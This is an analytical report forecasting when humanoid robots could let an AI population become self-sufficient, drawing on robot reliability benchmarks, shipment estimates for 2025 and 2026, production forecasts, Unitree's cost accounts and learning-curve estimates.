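The Shanghai team's records allow an estimate of how often a robot would need human help with simulated housework. One run of the team's 1,000 BEHAVIOR trials took about 140 simulated hours. At the full system's success rate of 45.4%, 546 of those trials would fail. If a person had to step in once for each failure, the robot would work for about 15 minutes between interventions. The actual interval would probably be shorter, because some failed jobs would need help more than once.

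A factory robot that does one task a minute with 99.99% reliability would fail once in 10,000 minutes, or about a week of continuous work. Getting from 15 minutes to 10,000 would take a little over nine doublings. The speed of those doublings could help decide between Cotra and Lee:

- If the interval doubled every five months, robots would reach this level by late 2030, which would fit Cotra's earliest dates.
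- If it doubled every year, they would reach it in early 2036. Robots would then be reliable at about the time Cotra expects self-sufficiency, but the industry would have no time left to build enough of them.
- If Starship's 87% reduction happened between 2018 and 2025, the distance between interventions doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate robots would need until about 2050, which is closer to Lee's view.

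These dates are only illustrations. They come from comparing varied housework with an easier, repeated factory task, and nobody has published enough data to show which rate applies to general-purpose robots. Lee's example of Waymo is also a reason not to assume the rate will stay constant. Even robots that needed only one intervention a week would not be self-sufficient unless other robots could provide it.

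### How the scores can mislead

Developers can raise a robustness score by training for the test. Fei and colleagues tested this by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with changed conditions, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from a few factors. Success with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how the controller would handle a change missing from its training.

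Training for expected changes is reasonable for a company that wants a robot to do one job in one factory. It would help an AI population with no people to call on less, because some faults would be ones nobody had foreseen. A hidden test that changes every year would be better evidence that robots can cope with such faults. The BEHAVIOR Challenge already uses hidden test cases for its final ranking, but they come from the same 100 tasks that competitors train on.

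Designers also tend to choose changes that are easy to simulate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) goes further than most, with 22 changes at the start of a task and 20 that happen partway through, such as the robot losing its grip. But it doesn't vary the weight of objects, their stiffness or the friction between surfaces. Those properties matter a great deal when a robot has to loosen a corroded bolt or pull out a stuck cable. None of the LIBERO tests includes the dust, vibration and mud that a robot would face in a mine.

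No benchmark described here is set in a chip factory, a power plant or a mine. Kitchens are untidy and varied, so success there is some evidence of general skill, but mistakes there rarely do much harm. Robots might do better in data centres, because these are tidier than kitchens and their owners can redesign them. A data centre version of BEHAVIOR, with tasks such as replacing a failed server or finding a leaking pipe, would be much more useful for this forecast.

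Simulated scores can show progress early because researchers can test a new controller within days, long before anyone builds a fleet of robots to use it. But the scores can also quickly get too high to show much further progress, as LIBERO's did. If the top BEHAVIOR score rose by another 0.35 in 2027, it would be close to the maximum of 1, while physical robots might still fail often.

Sudden jumps make it risky to extend any of these trends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the challenge closed to new entries in mid-October. Larchenko and colleagues had their version working only a day or two before the deadline, yet on its 14 tasks it scored about six times as high as a trained controller they had spent months improving. A forecast based only on the trained controller's progress would have predicted that such scores would take much longer to reach.

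## How many humanoid robots are being made

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, by one widely quoted count, and are on course for about 54,000 in the full year, roughly three times the 2025 total. Cotra and Lee both said they would watch the number of humanoids, so this growth is some evidence for the shorter forecast. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the robots perform for audiences, guide visitors or collect training data. Probably only about one in ten does physical work in a factory, warehouse or similar workplace.

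### Counts for 2025

Estimates for 2025 range from 7,000 robots to more than 20,000. The lowest is from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Three market research firms give higher figures: Counterpoint Research in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), IDC in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and Interact Analysis in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports an estimate by a fourth firm, Omdia. The blog From the Trenches World Report (2026) quotes one by the bank UBS.

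| Who counted | Robots in 2025 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | About 7,000 | Sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use | International Federation of Robotics |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | Shipments | Ngo |
| Counterpoint | About 16,000 | Installations | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Shipments | IDC |
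| UBS | About 18,600 | Shipments | From the Trenches World Report |
| Interact Analysis | Over 20,000 | Production | Interact Analysis |

The federation's figure is low partly because it counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres, and small models sell well. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) names the G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, and the X series, from its rival AgiBot, as the main models in the small humanoid market. The federation also totals sales from a sample of 238 service robot suppliers without scaling the result up to the whole industry.

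The gap is not explained by whether wheeled robots are counted. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that the federation does not require legs, but excludes consumer and military models. Omdia seems to include wheeled robots too. The Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), which summarises Omdia's report, describes AgiBot's range as full-size, half-size and wheeled, and Omdia's figure for AgiBot is about the same as Counterpoint's.

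Unitree's sales of humanoid robots in 2025 were only 9% below its production. According to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, partly because some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots. If other companies are similar, the difference between production and sales would account for a small part of the gap between Omdia's 13,000 and Interact Analysis' 20,000.

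Some of the rest is probably error. Counterpoint estimated that Unitree made 27% of the robots installed in 2025, or about 4,300, which is 1,200 fewer than Unitree reports shipping. Analysts also have to estimate sales for many private companies that publish much less than Unitree does.

### Counts for 2026

The gaps between estimates have widened in 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Liao reports a much higher one from Zhang Feng, who heads a national industry group in China. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) published Counterpoint's third-quarter figures in December.

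| Who counted | Period | Robots shipped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | January to June | About 19,100 worldwide | TechRepublic |
| Counterpoint | January to June | Over 22,000 worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| Chinese industry group | January to June | Over 40,000 from China, or 97% of the world total | Liao |
| Counterpoint | July to September | Over 16,000 worldwide | ITHome |
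| Counterpoint | January to September | Over 38,000 worldwide | ITHome |

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint seem to define humanoids similarly. Forbes notes that both rank the same five companies in the same order and give Unitree a 31% share. But they disagree about how many robots the leaders shipped. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 and Unitree with more than 7,000, while Smart Analytics Global credits them with 8,400 and 5,900. AgiBot and Unitree account for about four fifths of the difference between the two firms' totals.

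The Chinese industry group's figure is much harder to reconcile with the others. If Counterpoint is right about AgiBot and Unitree, other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots in six months, at least four times what Counterpoint's figures leave for the rest of the world. This is possible, because China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and an average of about 170 robots each would be enough. The group may also have included very small or cheap models that other analysts leave out, but Liao notes that the group did not disclose how it counted.

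Counterpoint's figures are a safer basis for a forecast, since at least one company's records roughly match them. They imply that AgiBot shipped about 19,400 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and AgiBot says it had produced 20,000 in total by then. The check is not fully independent, because AgiBot quotes Counterpoint's numbers and may have supplied them.

### Who buys humanoid robots

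More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment or to research and data collection, according to Counterpoint. About 19% went to guiding visitors and similar services, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics.

Entertainment includes a rental market in China, where companies hire robots for performances. Universities and laboratories buy robots such as Unitree's G1 for research and teaching. Data collection means using robots to record the movements that controllers learn from. Leju Robotics, another Chinese maker, has supplied several centres built for this. These robots produce nothing that a factory could use, but they could indirectly help Cotra's forecast come true by supplying data for better controllers.

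Service jobs for robots grew fastest in the third quarter. ITHome reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. It also reports that the Chinese company Galbot has moved its robots from trials to daily work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan.

Counterpoint's market shares imply that more than half of that quarter's worldwide increase came from UBTECH, another Chinese company, which went from about 500 robots a quarter in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter. AgiBot's shipments fell slightly, from an average of 4,850 a quarter to about 4,600. UBTECH had launched a line of lifelike robots for reception desks, exhibitions and guided tours. Much of the growth came from these robots, whose main selling point is that they look and talk like people, so a forecaster who saw only the world total might overestimate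 progress towards robot labour.

Factories are still mostly running trials of humanoid robots. AgiBot's wheeled robots load machines and assemble parts for makers of consumer electronics and car components. UBTECH's Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. Susanne Bieller, the secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

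Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. This more optimistic figure seems to contradict Counterpoint, but the categories may differ. "Commercial" could include a robot that greets shoppers or dances at a paid event. The Vietnamese newspaper An Ninh Thủ Đô (2026) reports the same 70% and adds that the number of robots doing economically valuable work is still fairly small.

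Many buyers also order robots for reasons other than saving labour. Interact Analysis found that government subsidies, strategic investments and partnerships between suppliers drove most real-world projects in 2025. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that Beijing has told local governments to subsidise robotics startups with land and office space, and told banks to lend to them on favourable terms. A change in policy could therefore reduce orders even if the robots kept improving.

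### What share does productive work?

The most direct estimate, from Interact Analysis, is that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world applications. That is roughly 2,000 robots, up from dozens in 2024. Most were in small trials, so fewer than 2,000 were probably doing a job that an employer would otherwise have paid a person to do.

Counterpoint's figures suggest an upper limit on the share of robots shipped in 2026 that do productive work. Manufacturing, warehousing and logistics took 18% of shipments in the first half of the year, or about 4,000 robots. ITHome reports that projects in these industries are still at the proof-of-concept stage, in which a company tests whether a robot can do a job. If about half of these 4,000 robots do regular work, the productive share is about 9% of shipments.

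A reasonable estimate of the productive share for 2026 is therefore about 10%, or 5,400 of 54,000 robots, with a range of 5% to 18%. Including guides and receptionists would raise the share to between 25% and 37%. The estimate excludes them because an AI population without humans would have no visitors to guide, though these robots may well earn money for their owners now.

Even the productive robots do not all replace human workers. The International Federation of Robotics says that most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation. A remote operator can work away from danger or in a country with lower wages, but controlling the robot still takes that person's time.

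The share of shipped robots that do productive work would be a better indicator than total shipments if someone published it every quarter with a clear definition. A robot should count as productive if it does regular work for a paying customer, without a dedicated operator, several months after delivery. Repeat orders would be good supporting evidence, since a company that buys ten robots for a trial and then orders 500 more has presumably found them useful.

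### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2026 differed by a factor of six, even after allowing for some that cover only China.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 14,000 in January, later 28,000, then 50,000 in June | 446,000 | Global Times |
| UBS | 30,000, or 40,000 in its most optimistic case | – | From the Trenches World Report |
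| Counterpoint | Over 50,000 | – | Counterpoint Research |
| Smart Analytics Global | Nearly 60,000 | 500,000 | TechRepublic |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | Reuters |
| IDC | – | Over 510,000 | IDC |

Morgan Stanley's January forecast for the whole year had already proved too low by the end of June, even though the bank counts only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that companies keep for themselves. UBS also underestimated demand. Counterpoint counted 38,000 robots in nine months, which was already close to UBS's most optimistic figure for the year.

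Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks too high, because companies would have to ship 52,000 robots in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the previous one. But if the Chinese industry group is right that Chinese makers shipped 40,000 by June, 90,000 could be about right, or even low. The counts differ enough that any bet on a shipment forecast would need to specify which one will settle it.

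UBS was more accurate about what the robots would be able to do. It expected only a small proportion to complete simple tasks autonomously outside entertainment and robot training, regardless of how many were made. So far, analysts have underestimated humanoid sales, but cautious forecasts about useful work have been accurate.

Companies' own plans need more scepticism. According to UBS, Tesla plans a production line for a million of its Optimus humanoids a year, with production starting at the end of 2026. That is more than 1,200 times the number Tesla installed in 2025, which Counterpoint puts at just under 5% of all installations, or fewer than 800 robots. Tesla showed no sign of a rapid increase in the first half of 2026 either, when Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of shipments, according to Smart Analytics Global, and all other makers together shipped fewer than 600 robots.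 However, Tesla uses Optimus in its own factories, so counts of robots delivered to customers could miss some of them.

Manufacturers can build capacity well before they have the sales to use it, so capacity can be an early sign of growth, but only if demand follows. By the end of 2025, UBTECH could make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year, but it sold only 1,079 that year. Counterpoint's market shares imply that it delivered about 4,100 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, so it has since used much more of that capacity. UBTECH has also raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory robot, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

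### When could there be 100 million?

Lee thinks self-sufficient AI would need 100 million to a billion robots, while Cotra guesses that millions would be enough. Extrapolating current growth gives a rough estimate of when companies would have made that many.

Assume that shipments in the last quarter of 2026 match the 16,000 of the third quarter. The total for the year would then be 54,000. If output is multiplied by *g* every year, the number of robots made from 2026 onwards, after *n* years including 2026, is:

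Cumulative output = 54,000 × (*gⁿ* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

If production doubles every year, companies will have made 55 million robots by the end of 2035 and 110 million by the end of 2036. If it triples, they will pass 100 million in 2033. Slower growth delays the date considerably:

| Growth in output | Output in 2030 | Total passes 1 million | Total passes 10 million | Total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
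| 50% a year | 270,000 | 2031 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 75% a year | 510,000 | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
| Doubles every year | 860,000 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Triples every year | 4.4 million | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |

The forecasts of about 500,000 robots in 2030 imply growth of roughly 75% a year, and Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million implies slightly more than 100%. Growth has been faster than either so far, but it is slowing. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* reports that shipments grew about sixfold in 2025. They will roughly triple in 2026. Within 2026, Counterpoint's figures rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, a doubling every eight or nine months.

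The growth rate matters more than disagreements about the starting count. If companies made twice as many robots in 2026 as Counterpoint estimates, annual doubling would produce 100 million in 2035 instead of 2036. Counting only the 5,400 robots that may be doing productive work would move the date to 2040. But if we keep Counterpoint's count and assume growth of 50% a year instead of doubling, reaching 100 million would take six years longer.

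Not subtracting scrapped robots from the total also makes little difference while output is doubling, because most robots would be new. If every robot lasted only three years, about 97 million of the 110 million would still be working at the end of 2036.

The most important assumption is that the robots will be good enough to do the work. Lee would start counting years of growth only once a good prototype existed. The 2036 date for 100 million robots happens to match Cotra's forecast for self-sufficiency, but it doesn't support that forecast if most of those robots can only dance or greet customers.

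### What could break the curve

If production doubled every year, manufacturers would make 55 million humanoids in 2036 alone. Factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, after decades of commercial use (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Humanoid production would have to reach about 90 times that rate within ten years.

Weak demand seems the most likely reason for growth to stop, because laboratories and entertainment companies need a limited number of robots. Suppose that entertainment, research and data collection account for 60% of the 54,000 robots in 2026, and that demand for these uses doubles twice more and then levels off at about 130,000 a year. For total output to keep doubling every year until 2030, employers in services and industry would have to buy about 730,000 robots in 2030, compared with about 22,000 in 2026. Growth in their purchases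 would have to speed up to about 140% a year.

Interact Analysis doubts that this will happen so soon. It thinks humanoids cannot yet combine autonomous operation, a wide range of tasks and a good enough return on investment, and it expects large-scale commercial growth only after 2032. It forecasts just over 700,000 shipments for real-world applications in 2035, whereas annual doubling would give nearly 28 million robots of all kinds that year. The International Federation of Robotics also expects no mass adoption of general-purpose humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

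Counterpoint is more optimistic. Its associate director, Ethan Qi, expects more noticeable growth among logistics companies, electronics makers and car suppliers in the first half of 2027. If the combined share of manufacturing, warehousing and logistics were still around 18% at the end of June 2027, Interact Analysis' later date would look more plausible.

Poor hands would similarly limit demand, because a robot that can carry boxes but can't fit a cable is useful to far fewer buyers. Manufacturers could still sell many robots for simple jobs, so shipments might grow quickly for several years before this limit became visible.

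Parts could become scarce too. A humanoid needs gears and motors at dozens of joints, and most of the motors contain magnets. If every robot's hands had 13 motorised joints each, like those of the new Atlas, making 55 million robots a year would take 1.4 billion small motors for the hands alone. Suppliers would have years to expand as output grew, but a shortage of precision gears or magnet materials could slow every humanoid maker at once. Shipment figures would not show this in advance, so orders and delivery times for these parts would be a useful additional indicator.

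An Ninh Thủ Đô reports that in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and their components, citing national security and cybersecurity. TechRepublic describes a broader rule that generally prevents new models of foreign-made advanced robots from getting the approval they need from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment. Companies can still sell models already approved, and the government can grant conditional exceptions.

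This will probably have little immediate effect on world shipments, since Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers bought more than 85% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. It could matter much more for self-sufficient AI, because several of the largest AI companies and many of their data centres are in the United States. Non-Chinese makers shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in that half-year. At that rate they would make fewer than 1,200 a year, and their output would have to double five and a half times to match the world's 2026 output. If the United States could not import Chinese robots or parts, its robot workforce might lag several years behind China's, unless American factories expanded unusually fast.

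### What converted car factories could make

Extrapolating from shipments can also produce dates that are too late, because today's output is limited by demand rather than manufacturing capacity. Carmakers already know how to mass-produce complicated machines with motors, batteries, wiring and sensors. If a robot became good enough to replace millions of workers, carmakers would have a strong reason to convert some of their factories to make it.

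Suppose a factory that makes 250,000 cars a year, each weighing 1,500 kilograms, switched to making humanoids weighing 75 kilograms. If it made as many robots as it had made cars, it would produce 250,000 a year, more than four times the world's 2026 output. If it produced the same total weight, it would make five million a year. Both estimates are rough, but the lower one is safer because a humanoid has many more precision joints than a car and the factory's existing suppliers may not make the parts. Even at the lower rate, four such factories could produce a million robots a year.

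This reasoning fits Denain and Rivière's estimate that a surge in demand could raise output to between 1.5 and 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030. Output would have to grow 2.3-fold to 2.7-fold every year from 54,000 in 2026, which is roughly as fast as shipments grew during 2026. Their estimate is three to six times the roughly 500,000 that most market analysts expect for 2030.

Tesla plans a production line for humanoid robots, and UBS reports that Boston Dynamics, which the carmaker Hyundai owns, plans enough capacity to make 30,000 Atlas robots in 2028. If Tesla's line ran at half its planned capacity by 2030, it would make as many robots as most analysts forecast for the whole world.

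Low shipments in 2028 would not rule out Cotra's date, because production could rise very quickly after the first humanoid that employers wanted in large numbers. Signs that would appear before shipments rose include carmakers ordering equipment for robot assembly, gear and motor makers building new plants, and factories that had finished a trial placing much larger orders without a subsidy.

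## What a humanoid robot costs

A humanoid robot can already cost less than a car. In 2025 Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of about $25,000 and spent about $9,000 making each one. Most of these robots are used for performances, greeting visitors or research. Nobody yet sells a robot that could do a maintenance technician's job, so there is no price for one. Lee said he would move his forecast earlier if costs fell faster than he expected, but Unitree's prices are weak evidence for Cotra's view because they are for robots that do other work.

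### List price, parts cost and production cost

Reports about the cost of humanoids often confuse three amounts. The list price is what a company advertises, usually for the most basic version. The parts cost, or bill of materials, is what the maker pays for motors, gears, sensors and other components. The full production cost adds assembly workers' wages and the cost of running the factory, but leaves out research and marketing. A company can therefore charge more than its production cost and still lose money.

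The best evidence comes from the audited accounts in Unitree's listing prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026). Its humanoids sold for an average of ¥166,400 in 2025, or about $24,700 at 6.75 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in August 2026. Each cost about ¥61,300 ($9,100) to produce, based on the total cost of sales for humanoids divided by the number sold. Materials made up 82% of production costs across all Unitree's products, so if humanoids were typical, the materials for each cost about ¥50,000 ($7,400).

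List prices can be much lower than what buyers pay. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* gives the starting price of the G1, Unitree's main model, as ¥85,000. That is about half the average price of a Unitree humanoid in 2025, probably because many buyers chose better-equipped versions or larger models.

The table below adds prices from Fortune (2026), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan and the think tank RethinkX. The UBTECH figure is an estimate. According to Unitree's prospectus, humanoids brought in 41.1% of UBTECH's 2025 revenue of about ¥2 billion, and the company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids. That comes to about ¥760,000 each, although the revenue may include services or smaller models.

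| Robot | Price | Type of price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | ¥29,900 ($4,400) | Starting list price | 2025 | Gasgoo |
| Unitree G1 | ¥85,000 ($12,600) | Starting list price in China | May 2024 | Gasgoo |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | List price | March 2026 | Fortune |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Early-access price | 2026 | Al Bayan |
| All Unitree humanoids | ¥166,400 ($24,700) | Average received | 2025 | Unitree |
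| UBTECH full-size humanoids | About ¥760,000 ($113,000) | Estimated average received | 2025 | Unitree |
| High-end industrial humanoids | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Typical price | – | RethinkX |

The robots closest to factory work are still expensive. UBTECH, which makes the Walker S, received more than four times as much per robot as Unitree did.

### What the parts cost

Analysts' estimates of parts costs are mostly well above Unitree's. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) estimated that the parts of a typical humanoid would cost about $35,000 by the end of 2025 if most of them came from China. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives an industry-wide range. OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060* reports a Bank of America estimate for the second generation of Tesla's Optimus, and Miller (2026),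 in *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus*, describes a part-by-part analysis of that robot's cost.

| Robot | Cost | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree humanoids, 2025 average | $9,100 | Full production cost | Unitree |
| Typical humanoid with mostly Chinese parts, 2025 | $35,000 | Parts | Bank of America Institute |
| The same, forecast for 2030 | Under $17,000 | Parts | Fortune |
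| Tesla Optimus Gen 2 | $50,000 to $60,000 | Cost per unit | OODA Loop |
| Tesla Optimus Gen 2 | About $55,000 | Parts | Miller |
| Humanoids in general | $30,000 to $150,000 | Parts | McKinsey |
| Western robots at the pilot stage | $90,000 to $100,000 | Production cost | Fortune |

Unitree's whole production cost is about a quarter of what Bank of America expected the parts alone to cost. One reason is that the bank assumed a more elaborate robot, with 30 actuators, a depth camera, a laser scanner and hands with six degrees of freedom. Unitree's best-selling model is medium-sized, and the company sells dexterous hands as separate components. Unitree also makes many parts itself, which 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, calls the key to its cost control. Unitree's humanoids share some parts with its four-legged robots, which it had been selling for years.

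Legs and hands account for more than half the cost of parts for Optimus. Miller reports that the legs and related hardware cost about $21,000 and the hands about $9,500. A maker could save much of the $21,000 by using wheels instead. Losing the legs would matter little on the flat floor of a data centre, but a wheeled robot couldn't climb a ladder in a power plant. Better hands would raise costs. Bank of America's $35,000 robot has simple hands, which the bank thinks could perform 60 to 70% of the functions of human hands.

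Robots built without Chinese parts seem to cost much more, but the published figures exaggerate the difference. The $90,000 to $100,000 figure for Western robots is a production cost that includes labour, and it applies to robots built in small numbers. Chinese parts may also be cheaper partly because they are lower quality, since Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* notes that Chinese suppliers are still trying to close a gap in precision. Even so, analysts quoted in OODA Loop's *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China* doubt that Tesla can reach its $20,000 target without Chinese suppliers. The American ban on some Chinese robot components could therefore make humanoids more expensive in the United States.

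### The learning curve

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers simplify the design and suppliers build larger factories. A learning curve describes this by assuming that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles:

*C* = *C₀* × (1 − *L*)^*d*, where *d* = log₂(*N* / *N₀*)

*C₀* is the cost when companies have made *N₀* robots in total, *C* is the cost when they have made *N*, *L* is the learning rate and *d* is the number of doublings from *N₀* to *N*.

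Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and the learning rate is 20%, meaning that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%. A thousandfold rise in cumulative output is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which would reduce the cost to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), or about $2,200. If annual output doubled every year, cumulative output would take about ten years to rise a thousandfold.

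Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have both had learning rates of roughly 20% over several decades. Rates for industrial robots are harder to estimate because average prices mix small assembly arms with large welding machines, and newer models are often more precise.

Humanoids may not get cheaper the way solar panels did. Their batteries, cameras and chips come from industries that already make them in huge numbers, so even a million robots would add little to the cumulative output of those parts. Most of the cost savings from production experience would have to come from parts that few other products need, such as hands and the precision screws that turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. McKinsey says that suppliers have little reason to build production lines for such parts while demand is low, but high costs help keep demand low. Bank of America says that mass production of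 some of these parts needs special grinding machines, and a few European and Japanese companies dominate the market for those machines.

Simpler designs could avoid part of this problem. Some makers may replace the expensive screws with an ordinary type, or use cheaper leg gears that also withstand knocks better. Savings like these could come suddenly, so a smooth learning curve would not predict them well.

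### Has anyone measured a learning rate for humanoids?

Humanoids have been on sale for too short a time to give a reliable learning rate, but Unitree's accounts allow a rough estimate:

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Production cost per robot | Gross profit per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | ¥593,400 | ¥73,200 | ¥520,200 |
| 2024 | 412 | ¥260,400 | ¥80,100 | ¥180,400 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | ¥166,400 | ¥61,300 | ¥105,100 |

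RethinkX cites what appears to be the same fall in price, from about $85,000 to $25,000, and attributes falling robot costs to experience curves (learning curves). But Unitree's production cost fell by only 16% in the two years that its average price fell by 72%. The 2023 price is based on five robots, sold when hardly any other humanoids were available, and Unitree says it isn't comparable with later prices.

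The change from 2024 to 2025 is more informative. Unitree's cumulative sales rose from 417 humanoids to 5,632, which is 3.75 doublings. The average price fell by 36%, which would imply a learning rate of 11%. Production cost fell by 23%, which implies a rate of only 7%.

Even the 7% figure could be too high, because the G1 costs less to make than the older, full-size H1 and made up more of the sales. It could also be too low, because Unitree had already been making the parts that its humanoids share with its four-legged robots, so those parts went through fewer than 3.75 doublings.

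Unitree's four-legged robots are a useful comparison because it has sold far more of them than humanoids. Their production cost fell from about ¥21,500 in 2023 to ¥13,100 in 2025. The learning rate was about 14% if only sales from 2023 onwards are counted. Including earlier sales would give fewer doublings and a higher rate, although the mix of models changed here too.

Bank of America's forecasts imply a learning rate of about 10%, which is between those two. A later report from Bank of America Institute forecasts that annual shipments will grow from 20,000 in 2025 to 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If growth is steady after 2026, cumulative output will double about seven times between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. Over the same period, the cost of parts is forecast to fall from $35,000 to $17,000.

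| Learning rate | Where the rate comes from | Cost of a $20,000 robot after a thousandfold rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Unitree's humanoids, 2024 to 2025 | $9,700 |
| 10% | Bank of America's forecasts | $7,000 |
| 14% | Unitree's four-legged robots, 2023 to 2025 | $4,400 |
| 20% | Solar panels and batteries, roughly | $2,200 |

These differences would matter less than they appear to. At $9,700, a robot that could do a manual worker's job would cost about a quarter of an American manual worker's yearly pay, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that even a $100,000 robot could pay for itself within months. Today's prices are already low enough for rapid adoption, so a further fall would bring self-sufficient AI much closer only if the robots could also do the work.

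### Why average prices can mislead

A company's average price falls when it sells smaller robots, even if no model gets cheaper. This probably happened at Unitree again in 2026. According to Global Times (2026), the company's revenue was ¥1.82 billion in the first nine months, including ¥665 million in the third quarter, which leaves about ¥1.15 billion for the first six months. If half of that came from humanoids, as in 2025, and Unitree shipped 5,900 to 7,000 of them in those six months, as the two main market research estimates suggest, their average price was ¥82,000 to ¥98,000.

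That would be little more than half the 2025 average. The estimate is rough, because robots can ship before their sales are booked and humanoids may have brought in a larger share of revenue. But even at a 70% share, the average would be below ¥140,000. Sales of the small R1, which starts at ¥29,900, probably explain part of the difference, and they are weak evidence of what a robot that could work in a factory would cost.

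Competition also lowers prices without making robots cheaper to produce. Between 2024 and 2025, Unitree's average price fell by ¥94,000, but lower production costs account for only about ¥19,000 of this. The rest reduced its gross profit per robot. Unitree's prospectus attributes the lower average price partly to the G1 and partly to price cuts in response to new competitors. Unitree still charged well over twice its production cost, so it could cut prices much further before losing money on each robot.

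Several of its rivals are losing money overall. UBTECH lost about ¥715 million in 2025, excluding one-off items, and Leju Robotics lost ¥78 million, or 30% of its revenue. Both companies sold their products for more than they cost to make, but not by enough to cover research, marketing and administration. Investors are in effect paying part of the cost of developing the robots, and if they stopped doing so, prices could rise even as production became more efficient.

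Subsidies can have a similar effect. Government grants were only about 1% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, so they explain little of its low prices. But subsidies may explain some of its sales, since demand comes mostly from universities and government-backed projects, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026). These buyers don't need a robot to earn back its price, so their purchases are weak evidence that it can do useful work.

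Trade policy can raise robot prices. The Standard's *Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree prices IPO at 61 billion yuan valuation* (2026) reports that Unitree earned 13.3% of its 2025 revenue in the United States and that new American tariffs could hurt its overseas growth. A tariff would raise the price for American buyers without changing the cost of making the robot in Hangzhou.

### Prices depend on human wages

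Even an accurate production cost is an imperfect guide to self-sufficiency, because it depends on what people are paid. Direct labour was only 8% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, but the company buys many components and raw materials from suppliers, and its own production machinery had cost only about ¥13 million by the end of that year. Most of the human labour behind its robots is therefore recorded in its accounts as the cost of materials.

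A robot could be cheap because low-paid people assemble its parts by hand, even if no machine could do that work. Another could be expensive because it comes from a highly automated factory in a country with high wages. An AI population without humans would find the second robot easier to reproduce. It would pay no wages, but it would need energy, materials and robot labour to build each new robot.

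### The price of a fixed capability

A better indicator would be the lowest price of a robot that can do a fixed set of tasks. Statistical agencies already adjust computer prices for quality, because a $1,000 laptop today does far more than one from 2006. An independent laboratory could choose 20 maintenance tasks, such as replacing a server fan or closing a stiff valve. A humanoid would qualify if it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts over a full working shift, without a remote operator. Each year the laboratory would publish the price of the cheapest robot that qualified.

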